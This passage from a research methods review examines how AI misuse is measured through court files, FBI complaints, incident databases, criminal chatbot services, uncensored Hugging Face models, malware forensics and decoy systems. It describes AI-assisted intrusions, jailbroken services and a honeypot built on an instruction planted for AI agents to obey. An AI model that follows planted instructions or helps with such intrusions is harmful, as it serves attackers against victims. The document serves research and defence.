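Two people checked a random sample of 50 of the machine's topic labels and reached a kappa of 0.86, a high level of agreement. But a sample that size would normally contain only about four opinions on harmful conduct, so the check provides little evidence of how accurate the labels are in the category that matters most here. The search would also miss a ruling that mentioned only ChatGPT or deepfakes.

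The larger problem is that the unit of analysis is the judicial opinion. Judges write opinions when the parties disagree, so a long patent dispute can produce several and a quick guilty plea may produce none. Yu and colleagues also compared their cases with the AI Incident Database and found large gaps between the harms people report and the harms courts hear about. They conclude that the outcomes depend more on which harms existing laws recognise than on where AI has caused harm.

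### Combining case files with interviews

Court files leave out most of an offender's working life, and interviews can fill some of that gap. Abubakari, Lazarus and Oseh-Ovarah (2026), in *A crime script perspective on mapping the entry, continuation, and exit pathways*, combined the two in a study of romance fraud in Ghana. They interviewed ten active and five former offenders, all men. They also searched Google and Google Scholar for phrases such as "romance scam Ghana court case" and found eight usable cases, all of them American.

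The researchers arranged the evidence into a crime script, which breaks an offence into the steps an offender takes. Two of them independently coded the evidence into four stages: preparation, setting up, the fraud itself and what came afterwards. The interviews were more informative about the early stages. Men described learning from a brother or a mentor, buying SIM cards and posing as American soldiers, because the uniform helped them win trust and gave them a reason never to meet. Case files provided better information about money. In one case, a victim had unknowingly laundered about $290,000 for the fraudsters, and her bank held her responsible for roughly $219,000 of it.

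The case files and the interviews mostly describe different people. At least five of the eight cases involve money laundering charges, often against people living in the US, whereas the interviewees were in Ghana and talked to victims. Two more files are weak evidence because one case was awaiting trial and the other is a victim's dispute with her bank. One of the laundering cases hadn't reached trial either. Abubakari and colleagues sensibly treat the files as supplementary and don't generalise from them.

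The researchers found that offenders quit because of pressure from the police, falling income or guilt. The files make the police look important because any set of prosecutions leaves out people who quietly gave up. The evidence for falling income and guilt comes from the former offenders.

The study is about how men enter, continue and leave romance fraud. Its method would also suit research on what AI adds to the fraud, but that would require newer files. Six of the eight used here have case numbers from 2022 or earlier, so nearly all the conduct in the files took place before ChatGPT existed.

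### Why AI is missing from the files

A fraud may last a year, the investigation another year, and the prosecution even longer, so finished cases show the tools people were using several years ago. The newest methods appear only in allegations that have not been tested in court.

Secrecy also keeps researchers from seeing some cases. Courts often seal an indictment until the police make an arrest, and Microsoft's suit also began under seal. Juvenile cases usually stay closed, so researchers can't see many of the cases involving schoolboys who nudify pictures of classmates. In child abuse cases, the images are the most direct evidence of what a model produced, but the public rightly can't see them.

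Plea bargaining removes more detail from court records. About nine in ten federal defendants plead guilty, so they have no trial at which an expert might explain how they used a model. If a prosecutor drops a charge that involved AI in exchange for a guilty plea to another charge, the final record may not mention AI. Researchers can partly correct for this by coding the original charges as well as the conviction.

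Court records often omit AI because nobody had a reason to mention it. To convict a defendant of wire fraud, a US prosecutor must prove that the defendant meant to cheat people and used electronic communications to do it. It makes no difference whether the defendant or a chatbot wrote the messages, and proving that ChatGPT wrote them would take time and give the defence something extra to dispute. In cases involving sexual images, the law that applies can depend on how someone made the image, so prosecutors have to address it. A collection of AI prosecutions will therefore contain too many image cases relative to fraud cases.

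Some cases never reach court because the law doesn't cover them. ABC News' *AI-generated child sexual abuse images are spreading* reports that a California district attorney couldn't prosecute eight cases involving AI until the state changed its law in 2024. If prosecutions rose afterwards, some of the increase would have come from the new law.

Reports far outnumber prosecutions. NBC News found 36 state and federal cases, brought over three years, that involved or mentioned AI-generated child abuse imagery. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), an article from the National Association of Attorneys General, puts the number of flagged reports to the US child-protection hotline at roughly 4,700 in 2023 alone. Dividing one figure by the other wouldn't give a prosecution rate, because several reports can concern one person and many concern people outside the US.

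### The FBI's 22,364 complaints

Crime complaints can include offenses that never lead to a prosecution, since a victim can file a complaint without knowing who the offender is. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 "AI related" complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of $893 million. These complaints made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses.

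The FBI's AI label means only that the information reported in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". FBI analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add labels like this one, but the definition doesn't require them to confirm that the offender used AI. The total for AI-related complaints can therefore include a victim who only suspects that a voice was cloned, or one who lost money to a fake trading program advertised as "AI-powered", even if the fraudsters used no AI. It leaves out victims who never suspected that they were dealing with a chatbot.

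The share of complaints that mention AI varies a lot between crimes:

| Crime type | All complaints | Mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Harassment and stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% |
| Business email fraud | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

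These shares probably reflect what victims can see. Investment fraudsters use fake videos of celebrities, which people may recognise as AI, while a well-written phishing email looks like any other email. The romance figure is an especially doubtful measure of AI use. Fewer than 3% of romance complaints mention AI, yet all 34 scam-compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT in their daily work. The FBI also thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI may be involved.

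The breakdown by crime type is also incomplete. Its rows add up to 13,496 complaints, leaving 8,868 (40%) with no crime type shown, compared with 24% for complaints of all kinds. The AI complaints with no crime type account for only about 11% of the losses, so many of them may be minor or too vague to classify, but the FBI doesn't explain the difference.

Others have since overstated what the total measures. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) described complaints that mention AI as "AI-enabled scams". Sundriyal and colleagues cite over 22,000 complaints "involving AI-enabled fraud", although the total also includes harassment, threats and other crimes that aren't fraud. The FBI encourages this by referring to losses from email scams "involving AI".

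The count began in 2025, so it can't yet show a trend. A rise in 2026 could come from more AI crime, but also from victims who have read about voice cloning and now mention it.

### Incident databases and who decides

Incident databases collect events from public reports, mostly in the news. The best known, the AI Incident Database, held 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). The database groups articles about the same event, so a widely reported deepfake is counted only once. But an incident there is an "alleged" harm or near-harm, so inclusion doesn't mean that anyone has confirmed it. Contributors fill in the basic details consistently but the optional ones, such as the attacker's intent, much less often, so a count of entries labelled as malicious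 may reflect how thoroughly people filled in the form.

Databases also differ in how they find incidents. People submit and review entries in the AI Incident Database and in a similar collection, AIAAIC. The OECD's monitor instead gathers news automatically and includes hazards that haven't yet harmed anyone. For those reasons, Li and colleagues left the OECD monitor out of their study of 499 incidents.

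The coders made a riskier choice in recording the worst case when a report didn't establish whether anybody had suffered harm. For example, when a chatbot had persuaded someone to have their dog put down, they assumed the decision was wrong. The rule is reasonable for listing what could go wrong, but it makes the dataset unsuitable for measuring how much harm occurred.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter rules for collecting incidents involving AI agents. Every entry needs a source and a word-for-word quotation that supports it, and coders mark missing facts as unknown. The researchers started with 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487. They also set aside 52 leads because they couldn't retrieve a supporting source. The registry excludes deepfakes, and many of its entries involve no attacker, so it provides little evidence about misuse,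 but a misuse database could adopt the same rules.

The percentage of cases that involve real harm can depend heavily on who submits them. Somebody suffered real harm in 92 of the 110 attacks seen in the wild, but in only 2 of the 199 weaknesses that researchers or companies had disclosed responsibly. The overall share, 38%, therefore depends largely on how many security researchers published their work. For entries in which a generative AI agent had acted, the share was 24%, but it rose to 40% when Kumar and colleagues excluded entries from the ten websites that had supplied the most.

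In all these sources somebody has to decide that AI was involved, and they use very different evidence:

| Source | Who decides | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Court file | An investigator or prosecutor, and occasionally a judge | Leaving AI out because the charge doesn't need it |
| FBI complaint | The victim mentions AI and an analyst applies the label | Missing hidden AI, or counting a sales pitch |
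| Abuse-image hotline | An analyst who examines the image | Taking a convincing fake for a photograph |
| AI Incident Database | A journalist or submitter, then an editor | Repeating an unproven claim |
| OECD monitor | Software that processes news stories | Including hazards or misreading an article |

Hotline staff look at the material itself, which gives better evidence of AI use than a victim's suspicion, although that evidence becomes harder to get as the images improve. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026), from the British charity that works to remove such images, counts 8,029 AI-generated images and videos that its staff assessed in 2025 as showing realistic child sexual abuse. This figure doesn't show how many people made the files, since one person could have made thousands of them.

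In important cases, researchers should trace the claim that AI was involved back to the first person who made it. A database entry may cite a newspaper that quotes a police officer repeating what a victim told him about a voice on the phone. If nobody recorded the call, the only evidence of AI is the victim's report that the voice sounded like her son's.

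## Finding AI use in malware, criminal services and open-weight models

Some offenders leave no usage logs with any company that might share them. They may buy access from a criminal seller, or run an open-weight model on their own computer, as the romance fraudster Tomas does for his cruder messages. Researchers can still buy the sellers' products, trace where the models came from, and examine files that attackers leave on exposed or seized computers.

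### Buying criminal AI services in 2023

In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums for terms related to language models. They found 25 adverts for 14 services, including WormGPT and EscapeGPT. They tried to get a copy of each service, always asking for a free sample before paying, and got nine. They paid for three others and received nothing, and the seller of another became suspicious when they asked how well it worked.

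The paper's total of 212 services is much larger because it includes 198 free bots on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where anyone can build a chatbot on top of an existing model. The researchers counted a bot if software flagged its description as unsafe and it gave a usable answer to a malicious request at least once in three tries. That shows what the bot could do, but not what its maker or users wanted, and some makers may just have wanted a chatbot with fewer restrictions.

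To find out which model each service ran on, the researchers read its code or hosting page, or watched the data it sent. Three services remained uncertain, so the researchers trained a classifier on 15,114 answers from six models to recognise which model had written a given answer. Its precision and recall were both 0.87. The classifier can only pick one of those six models, even if a service runs on a different one, but its results agreed with what the services claimed and with clues in their traffic.

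The researchers identified eight underlying models: four from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and two open-weight. So most of these "criminal" chatbots were ordinary commercial models with a new name and an added prompt. The companies had logs, but those would show the seller's or the hosting site's account rather than the buyers'. The researchers couldn't identify the model behind WormGPT or the other four services they failed to obtain.

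The products weren't very good. Of 50 programs that the services wrote to exploit two known vulnerabilities, 22 compiled and none worked. In a test, 83 participants recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails written before such chatbots existed.

WormGPT's payment addresses received $28,325 in under two months. This shows demand but not use, because the researchers were among the customers who paid and got nothing. Adverts are also a poor guide to what is available. Of the 25 adverts, 24 were still up in March 2024, but only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained still worked. Three had stopped when OpenAI retired the models they relied on, and two had lost their websites.

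### What has changed since

Those models are now long out of date, and criminal AI services now include more than chatbots with "GPT" in their names. *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (Check Point Research, 2026), a security company's report, describes EvilTokens, a phishing service that runs AI models in the background. Once the service has captured a victim's login, a small Llama model searches up to 5,000 stolen emails for payment details, and a larger one drafts a fraudulent email in the victim's style. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini translates stolen emails for criminals who can't read them.

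OpenAI's logs of this fraud would contain only translations. The Llama models are open-weight, so their developer, Meta, has no logs. Groq, which hosts the models for EvilTokens, might have some. The buyers don't need to know anything about AI, so asking them how they use it would reveal little.

Criminals also steal the keys that businesses use to access paid AI services. In an operation called Bissa Scanner, they broke into more than 900 systems and looked for keys to Anthropic, OpenAI and other providers. If they use a stolen key, the provider's log will point to the legitimate customer.

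Hughes and colleagues studied forums and found that most criminals who adopt AI use mainstream products. Studies of AI services advertised for crime therefore cover only a small part of the problem.

### Mapping uncensored models

An uncensored model has no effective safeguards against harmful requests, either because it never had any or because someone removed them. Zilong Lin, who led the 2023 fieldwork, also led the largest attempt to count these models. Testing every candidate wasn't practical. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 700,000 language models by June 2024, and each takes at least ten minutes to install, so installing them all on one machine would take over 13 years.

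Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used the models' family trees instead:

1. They collected 17,104 models, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored", and 1,309 datasets associated with them.
2. They made a graph with a point for each model and dataset, and an arrow from each one to anything derived from it. A model can come from another through further training, merging or compression.
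3. They turned each description into a list of numbers.
4. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored, 1,218 as censored and 171 datasets, based on what the descriptions said.
5. They trained a neural network to predict the remaining labels.

The network updates what it knows about each model using the models and datasets connected to it:

new numbers for a model = sum over its neighbours of (attention weight × transformed numbers for the neighbour)

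The weights add up to 1, and the network learns which neighbours to give larger weights. For example, one model's description doesn't mention whether the model has safeguards, but it names a training dataset full of harmful content, so the network can infer that the model is probably uncensored.

The network labelled 11,598 of the 17,104 models (68%) as uncensored. The researchers had searched for uncensored models, so this share doesn't apply to Hugging Face as a whole. On labelled models that it hadn't seen in training, the network was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for a keyword search. This test was probably too easy. The censored examples came from companies and non-profits, so the network could have scored well partly by distinguishing official releases from hobbyists' models.

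Lin and colleagues got better evidence by running the models. They sent 55 harmful requests to each of 84 models labelled uncensored and 22 labelled censored. The models labelled uncensored answered 69% of the requests without refusing, and the others answered 23%. The researchers report that all 84 were truly uncensored, but they had chosen only 48 at random, 12 for each method of making an uncensored model. The other 36 were models from which those 48 were derived.

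The study covers only text models. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that open-weight image models have tens of thousands of variants built to make intimate images of people without their consent.

### Why downloads aren't offenders

The 11,598 uncensored models had about 179 million downloads in total, an average of 15,461 each. Ten models account for nearly half of those downloads. The most popular, with almost 20 million, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model that its developer released without safeguards and that other people use to build ordinary products.

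A download count doesn't show who downloaded a model, why, or how many people use it. A company's server may download the same file every time it restarts, while a criminal can download a model once and pass copies to his friends. The total that includes Tomas's download also includes downloads by students, novelists and safety researchers.

Lin and colleagues also looked for signs that people were using the models, and found far smaller numbers:

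| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Models labelled uncensored | 11,598 |
| Compressed copies among them | 8,647 |
| Models running in web apps | 98, in 52 apps |
| Models named on three underground forums | 61, in 32 listings |

Even the 52 apps can't all be counted as criminal services, because 37 offered erotic role-play, much of which is legal between adults. Ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. The most worrying example was Muah.AI, an erotic role-play app on which journalists found prompts describing child sexual abuse. It had more than 14,000 active users, but the study can't show how many of them wanted such material.

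Fewer than 1% of the models turned up in the web apps, though people may be misusing others privately.

### VoidLink: a developer's open folder

Forensic investigators can sometimes find records of how an offender used AI. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) describes malware for controlling cloud servers. The malware's developer accidentally left a folder open on the internet. It contained source code, detailed work plans in Chinese, and files in which TRAE, an AI programming tool, had saved parts of the developer's instructions.

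The plans described three teams and about 30 weeks of work, which suggested a large organisation. But the earliest plan was dated 27 November 2025, and a test report dated a week later, on 4 December, recorded more than 88,000 lines of code. By then somebody had submitted a working copy to VirusTotal, a public malware-checking service. The submission matters because the developer could have changed the dates on his own files but not the submission date recorded by VirusTotal.

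VoidLink's code closely followed rules in the AI-written plans. When Check Point Research gave the same documents to TRAE, TRAE began to produce similar code.

These files prove that the developer used AI to plan the malware, and make it very likely that AI wrote most of the code. Check Point didn't have the full conversations, so it can't be certain who or what wrote each line. The experiment shows that AI could have written the code, but human programmers following such detailed instructions might have produced something similar. The speed of the work makes human authorship much less likely, though the developer had started from a small existing program. Check Point thinks one person probably directed the work, but nobody knows how long that person would have taken without AI.

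### The Mexican government breach

Between December 2025 and February 2026, somebody broke into nine Mexican government agencies. The company Gambit Security recovered files from the attacker's servers and published a technical report in April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*.

According to Check Point Research, the records contained 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands that AI had carried out. That is about five commands per prompt, so the attacker was delegating a lot of the work. Claude Code helped the attacker explore networks and break into them. GPT-4.1 analysed the stolen data, and the attacker used its findings to give Claude new tasks. These records are much stronger evidence than VoidLink's plans, because investigators could see both what the attacker requested and what the AI did.

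The count of commands doesn't measure uplift, however. Cybersecurity Dive, citing Gambit, reports that the attacker had compromised several of the victims by hand, without AI. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, covers more than 350 files from an attack on a water utility in Monterrey. Claude recognised a gateway to industrial equipment without any background information about such systems, but its attempt to guess the password failed. Dragos concluded that current models make industrial equipment easier for attackers to spot but give them no new abilities specific to it.

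Schneier notes in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts, which supports Gambit's description of how the attacker used Claude. But Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. Files on an attacker's server can show that data arrived there, but somebody has to compare them with the agencies' records to establish that they are genuine. The files also don't establish how many people were involved. Check Point refers to a single operator and Live Science to a small group.

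Investigators also can't assume that an AI tool found on a server carried out the attack. The Bissa Scanner operator left a server exposed too, and its contents showed that the operator had used Claude Code to help understand and repair the scanning software rather than to break into victims' systems.

These cases came to light because the attackers were careless. Every operation in Check Point's digest was discovered either through such carelessness or because an AI provider was monitoring its own service.

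### Malware that calls a language model

Malware may contain no sign that AI wrote it, but if it uses AI while it runs, it has to contain a model or a way to reach one. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* gives the example of LAMEHUG, which queries a language model for new code during an attack.

An analyst who takes such a program apart may find the prompt, the model's name, the service's web address and an access key. These show that the developer meant the program to call a model. The analyst also needs network records to show that it did so on a victim's computer. Learning what the model answered requires the provider's logs or a saved reply. The provider may be able to trace the key to an account, but if the key was stolen, the account will belong to another victim.

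### Why style and speed are weak evidence

Most investigators have only the malware or the victim's logs, so they look for signs that the attackers used AI. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, concluded that hackers in two Latin American campaigns had used AI. In one, the attackers tried nine versions of a program within two hours. Their server also held scripts with names like "exploit_creative" and "exploit_careful".

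The names look like a chatbot's work, but a frustrated programmer could also write nine versions in two hours. In the other campaign, Unit 42 found that the attackers' server had a web interface for chatting with AI models. That is better evidence that they used AI, but Unit 42 quotes no prompts, so readers can't tell which scripts AI wrote, if any.

How much a sign should change an investigator's mind depends on how common it is in malware that people wrote themselves:

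odds after seeing the sign = odds before × (share of AI-written malware with the sign ÷ share of other malware with it)

Suppose that 80% of AI-written malware has tidy code with detailed comments, and so does 20% of human-written malware. If AI writes half of all malware, a tidy program has an 80% chance of being AI-written. If AI writes a tenth of it, the chance is only 31%. Criminals can also delete the comments from AI-written code. Investigators shouldn't treat tidy comments and tidy file names as two independent signs of AI use, because a careful human may produce both.

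Inhumanly fast activity is also an ambiguous sign of AI use, because it could come from the kind of automated scripts that hackers used long before language models existed. A better sign is an attacker that repeatedly responds sensibly to unfamiliar error messages within seconds. Even this can mislead, because attackers can slow their AI down or prepare scripts for the errors they expect.

### Decoy systems

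*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes building decoys, known as honeypots, to attract AI attackers and record what they do. A decoy looks like a vulnerable computer but has no legitimate users, so nearly everyone who tries to break in is a suspect.

To tell AI from ordinary software, researchers could hide a harmless instruction on the decoy, such as a request to open a particular page. A simple script couldn't understand the instruction and would ignore it. A person might never see it, or might take a minute to decide what to do. An AI agent might obey within a second or two. A second decoy without the instruction would show how many visitors open that page anyway. If 40 of 10,000 visitors opened it on the first decoy and 10 of 10,000 on the second, about 30 of the 40 were probably responding to the instruction.

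A decoy records every visit, so researchers can calculate what share of visits come from AI agents, which they can't do with a seized server. But they can't tell how many people are behind those visits, because one AI agent could make thousands. Some visitors would also be security researchers testing their own agents. A decoy would miss attackers who choose their victims individually and AI agents that ignore instructions from strangers.

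## Measuring and correcting for selection bias

Most sources on misuse record only some of the cases that researchers want to count, although a decoy records every visitor. Percentages are accurate if every kind of case has the same chance of entering the data. Usually some kinds are more likely to be noticed than others, so a published percentage depends partly on which cases somebody noticed, as well as on what people did.

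### How detection changes a percentage

Suppose a company wants to know what share of the accounts misusing its chatbot are dangerous. The share it observes among its own cases is:

observed share = p·d₁ ÷ (p·d₁ + (1 − p)·d₂)

Here p is the true share of dangerous accounts, d₁ is the probability of detecting a dangerous account, and d₂ is the probability of detecting any other account. The numerator represents the dangerous accounts that enter the data, and the denominator represents all accounts that enter the data.

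Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 such accounts are dangerous, so p is 0.2. If the company catches 10% of the dangerous accounts and 5% of the others, it will have 200 dangerous cases and 400 others. A third of its cases are dangerous, although only a fifth of the accounts are. Catching 20% and 10% would also give a third, because d₁ and d₂ affect the result only through their ratio.

The formula is simpler with odds, which here means the number of dangerous accounts for each account that isn't dangerous:

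observed odds = true odds × (d₁ ÷ d₂)

In the example, the true odds are 0.25 and the ratio is 2, so the observed odds are 0.5. Someone who knows only the observed odds can't recover the true odds, because true odds of 0.5 and a ratio of 1 would also give 0.5.

### The rise in higher-risk accounts

Guru and colleagues scored the risk of hacking accounts that Anthropic had banned. The share scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second, so the odds rose about 2.5-fold, from 0.50 to 1.28. Even if the true mix of accounts never changed, a 2.5-fold rise in the relative chance of detecting or selecting the riskier ones would produce the whole increase. So would a rise of about 1.6-fold in both the true odds and that relative chance.

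This could happen at the imaginary company in two ways without any change in the hackers. The company might improve its detection and catch 25% of the dangerous accounts, while still catching 5% of the others. It would then have 500 dangerous cases and 400 others, so 56% of its cases would be dangerous. Or it might still catch 10% of the dangerous accounts but write up only 2% of the others, because its investigators have stopped bothering with minor cases. It would then have 200 dangerous cases and 160 others, which is also 56%. The total number of cases rises from 600 to 900 in the first version and falls to 360 in the second, so the totals for each half would help to show which had happened.

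Selection could matter as much as detection in this study, because an account was included only if Anthropic knew enough detail about its activity. Someone who uses Claude to move around inside a victim's network gives an investigator much more to describe than someone who asks for one phishing email.

Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed. The small shift in techniques, from building tools to working inside victims' networks, doesn't rule this out, because a detector that got better at spotting intrusions would produce the same shift.

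Anthropic's safety classifiers complicate matters further because they both help to find accounts and contribute to the risk score. A more sensitive classifier could find more risky accounts and give higher scores to accounts that Anthropic would have caught anyway. The formula accounts for only the first effect. Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to catch the highest-risk users, so the share could rise again next year even if hackers' behavior does not change.

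Several kinds of data would help to separate a change in hackers from a change in detection:

- **One detector for both periods.** Anthropic could run the same version of its classifiers, with the same selection rule, on the logs from both halves. If the share still rose as much, new software couldn't be the reason.
- **How each account came to light.** Tips from outside security companies don't depend on Anthropic's classifiers. A similar rise among those accounts would suggest a real change, unless the outsiders had also become better at finding dangerous hackers.
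- **Dates.** A jump in the week of a classifier update would point to detection. A gradual rise between updates would point to the hackers.
- **Planted accounts.** Staff could pose as hackers of different kinds and record how many of their accounts the company caught. This would measure d₁ and d₂ directly, provided the staff behaved like real hackers.

### Who appears in nudified images

Research on sexual deepfakes has a similar problem, except that the biggest difference is between websites. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a 4chan board where people ask strangers to make sexual images. They collected 3,661 threads from 27 January to 8 March 2026, with 49,874 images and videos, and processed them as follows:

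1. A classifier removed images that weren't sexually explicit, such as the ordinary photographs people post with their requests.
2. A commercial detector picked out images that AI had generated.
3. A second detector looked for real photographs in which AI had only removed the clothes, because the first tended to miss these.
4. The researchers checked 200 videos by hand and found that over 98% were AI-generated sexual content, so they counted all 8,203 videos they could process.
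5. Google's Gemini model judged whether each item showed a celebrity, and a second Gemini prompt checked the answer. Influencers with more than 10,000 followers counted as celebrities.

This left 24,105 items, 55.8% of which showed people who weren't celebrities. The abstract describes this as a significant shift from "only 4.7% in prior studies".

Cui and colleagues don't cite a source for the 4.7%. It may come from *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024), in which Han, Li and colleagues looked up the 1,942 people most often shown on what was then the largest site for sexual deepfakes and found that 95.3% were women, which leaves 4.7%. The match could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the 4.7% are people who weren't women rather than people who weren't famous.

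Han and colleagues found that 271 of the 1,942 people (14%) fell far below the site's standard for fame, which allowed only celebrities with at least 100,000 followers on most social networks. Some of the 271 would count as celebrities under the newer 4chan study's threshold of 10,000 followers, and only 29 had no online presence. By that lower threshold, the share of non-celebrities in Han and colleagues' data was therefore between about 1.5% and 14%.

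That is still far below 55.8%, but the venues differ as well as the dates, and a site that bans private individuals will have few of them in any year. Other earlier evidence has the same limitation. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched the model-sharing site Civitai for the tag "Celebrity" and found 34,439 downloadable models for imitating particular people.

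To separate the effect of venue from the effect of date, researchers need data from the same venue at two dates, or from two venues at the same date. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, provide some of this data. They read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the same 4chan board, dated November 2024 to September 2025. Of these, 86.1% asked for fake sexual images, and most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates. So the board already showed this pattern at least four months before Cui and colleagues began collecting data. The sample also overlaps with the last two months of the Civitai data, when celebrities dominated there.

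| Venue | Period | What researchers counted | Not celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MrDeepFakes | Up to November 2023 | The 1,942 people shown most often | At most 14% |
| 4chan board | November 2024 to September 2025 | A sample of requests | Most |
| 4chan board | January to March 2026 | Requests | 74.8% |
| 4chan board | January to March 2026 | Images and videos | 55.8% |
| 4chan board | January to March 2026 | Sexual models of particular people | At most 1.4% |

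The last three rows count different things, and because they come from one board in the same six weeks, neither venue nor date can explain why they differ. People share a model of a film star because many others want it, but a model of somebody's colleague interests only one person. Someone who wants a fake picture of a film star can also find one without asking, so requests probably overstate the share of demand for private individuals. The people who make the images also affect what gets requested, and one announced that he would accept only requests for people from real life, not celebrities.

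The detection formula can be applied to the requests with actual figures. Users answered 21.7% of requests for private individuals and 25.2% of those for celebrities. A researcher who saw only the answered requests would therefore find that 71.8% concerned private individuals, when the share among all requests was 74.8%. The distortion is only slight because the two response rates are similar.

Sites can differ a lot even over the same dates. Medeiros and colleagues compared another 4chan board with six Reddit communities over the same 165 days and found that 4chan users mentioned the board's favourite nudification model about 16 times as often per post as Reddit users did.

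Most of the jump from 14% or less to 55.8% could therefore come from the change of venue. There may still have been a real shift towards private individuals. Making a model of somebody used to take at least 20 clear photographs, while newer tools need only one, and private individuals appear in more of the videos (60.3%) than the images (53.5%). But nobody has yet measured the trend. A good way to measure it would be to have the same people code several years of requests from archives of the same board.

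The 55.8% is also a share of items rather than people. The celebrity items show about 2,700 celebrities, who appear in roughly four items each. Cui and colleagues say that private individuals appear in fewer items each but don't say how many private individuals there are. If they appeared in two items each on average, there would be about 6,700 of them, or 71% of the people shown.

Surveys of the public avoid the problem of choosing a website. In the ten-country survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2.2% of respondents, or about 350 people, reported being victims. Presumably almost all of them were private individuals, whom a study of a celebrity site would miss.

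### Estimating the number nobody saw

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many people are on neither. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many of the next catch have marks. The usual estimate is:

N ≈ n₁n₂ ÷ m

N is the size of the whole population, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers on the two lists, and m is the number on both.

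Suppose the police in one city have a list of 60 romance fraudsters, a bank has a list of 50, and 15 people are on both. The police list includes 15 of the bank's 50, or 30%. If it also includes 30% of all the fraudsters, there must be 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200 in total. The two lists contain 95 different people, so 105 are on neither list. With only 15 matches, the estimate is rough, and chance alone would allow a total from about 130 to 260.

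This works only if being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other. If the bank passes names to the police, the overlap might rise to 30, and the estimate would fall to 100 even though the number of fraudsters hadn't changed. Conversely, if an AI company bans people before they have any victims, few of them will appear in police files, so the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

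Two organisations' lists can be correlated even if the organisations share no information, because careless offenders are easier for everyone to catch. Suppose there are 100 careless fraudsters, each with a 50% chance of appearing on either list, and 100 careful ones, each with a 10% chance. Each list will have about 60 people. The overlap will be about 26 (25 careless people and one careful one), which gives an estimate of 138 instead of 200. People with no chance of appearing on one of the lists cause a worse problem. If both lists came from AI companies' logs, no calculation could account for someone who used only an open-weight model on his own computer.

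The method also requires researchers to recognise the same person on both lists. Tomas, the invented romance fraudster, has two forum names and four chatbot accounts, and his bank knows him by a fifth name. If researchers missed five of the 15 matches, the estimate would rise from 200 to 300. On the 4chan board, about 91% of posts are anonymous, so researchers usually have nothing to match. Good ethical practice can cause the same problem, because a team that replaces usernames with random codes and destroys the key can't compare its list with anyone else's.

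Capture–recapture estimates how many events are missing by counting how often different sources report the same event. Incident databases often contain such duplicates, but Kumar and colleagues warn that those in their registry of AI agent incidents can't be used this way, because the sources overlap and aren't random samples. Newspapers copy one another, and companies share tips, as Microsoft and Anthropic did over the hotel hacking campaign.

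The method is more promising inside one AI company, where every account has a number that makes matching easy. Suppose outside tips identify 20 dangerous accounts and 30 others, and the company's classifiers had already flagged 16 of the dangerous ones and nine of the others. The classifiers' detection probabilities would then be about 80% and 30%. Repeating the exercise every six months would show whether the ratio between these probabilities had changed, which readers need to know to interpret the rise from 33.5% to 56.1%. The tips would have to come from people who hadn't seen the classifiers' results.

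### Weighting the cases that were found

Researchers who know the detection probabilities can correct a percentage by weighting each case by 1 divided by its probability of detection. In the first example, the company caught 10% of dangerous accounts, so each of its 200 dangerous cases represents 10 accounts, while each of the 400 other cases represents 20. The weighted totals are 2,000 and 8,000, which gives the true share of dangerous accounts, 20%.

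Weights are most reliable when researchers have chosen the probabilities themselves. In the Cambridge forum study, a thread that the language model picked represents only itself, while each randomly drawn thread represents about 160. When researchers have to guess the probabilities, a wrong guess biases the estimate. Very large weights also magnify errors. If a case had a one in 1,000 chance of detection, a single coding mistake adds 1,000 nonexistent cases to the estimate. Weighting can't account for cases that had no chance of detection, because none of them appear in the sample. It also can't correct false answers in a survey, because it changes only how much each answer counts.

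A related method is to give every group the same mix of sources before comparing them. Kumar and colleagues found that real harm had occurred in 8% of incidents involving AI assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents, but most of the assistant cases were researchers' disclosures of weaknesses, which rarely involve real harm. When the team used a broader set of records and gave each level of autonomy the same mix of disclosures, attacks and accidents, the shares with real harm were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents. They don't treat these as final estimates, because some of the groups had only one or two cases to reweight.

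### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

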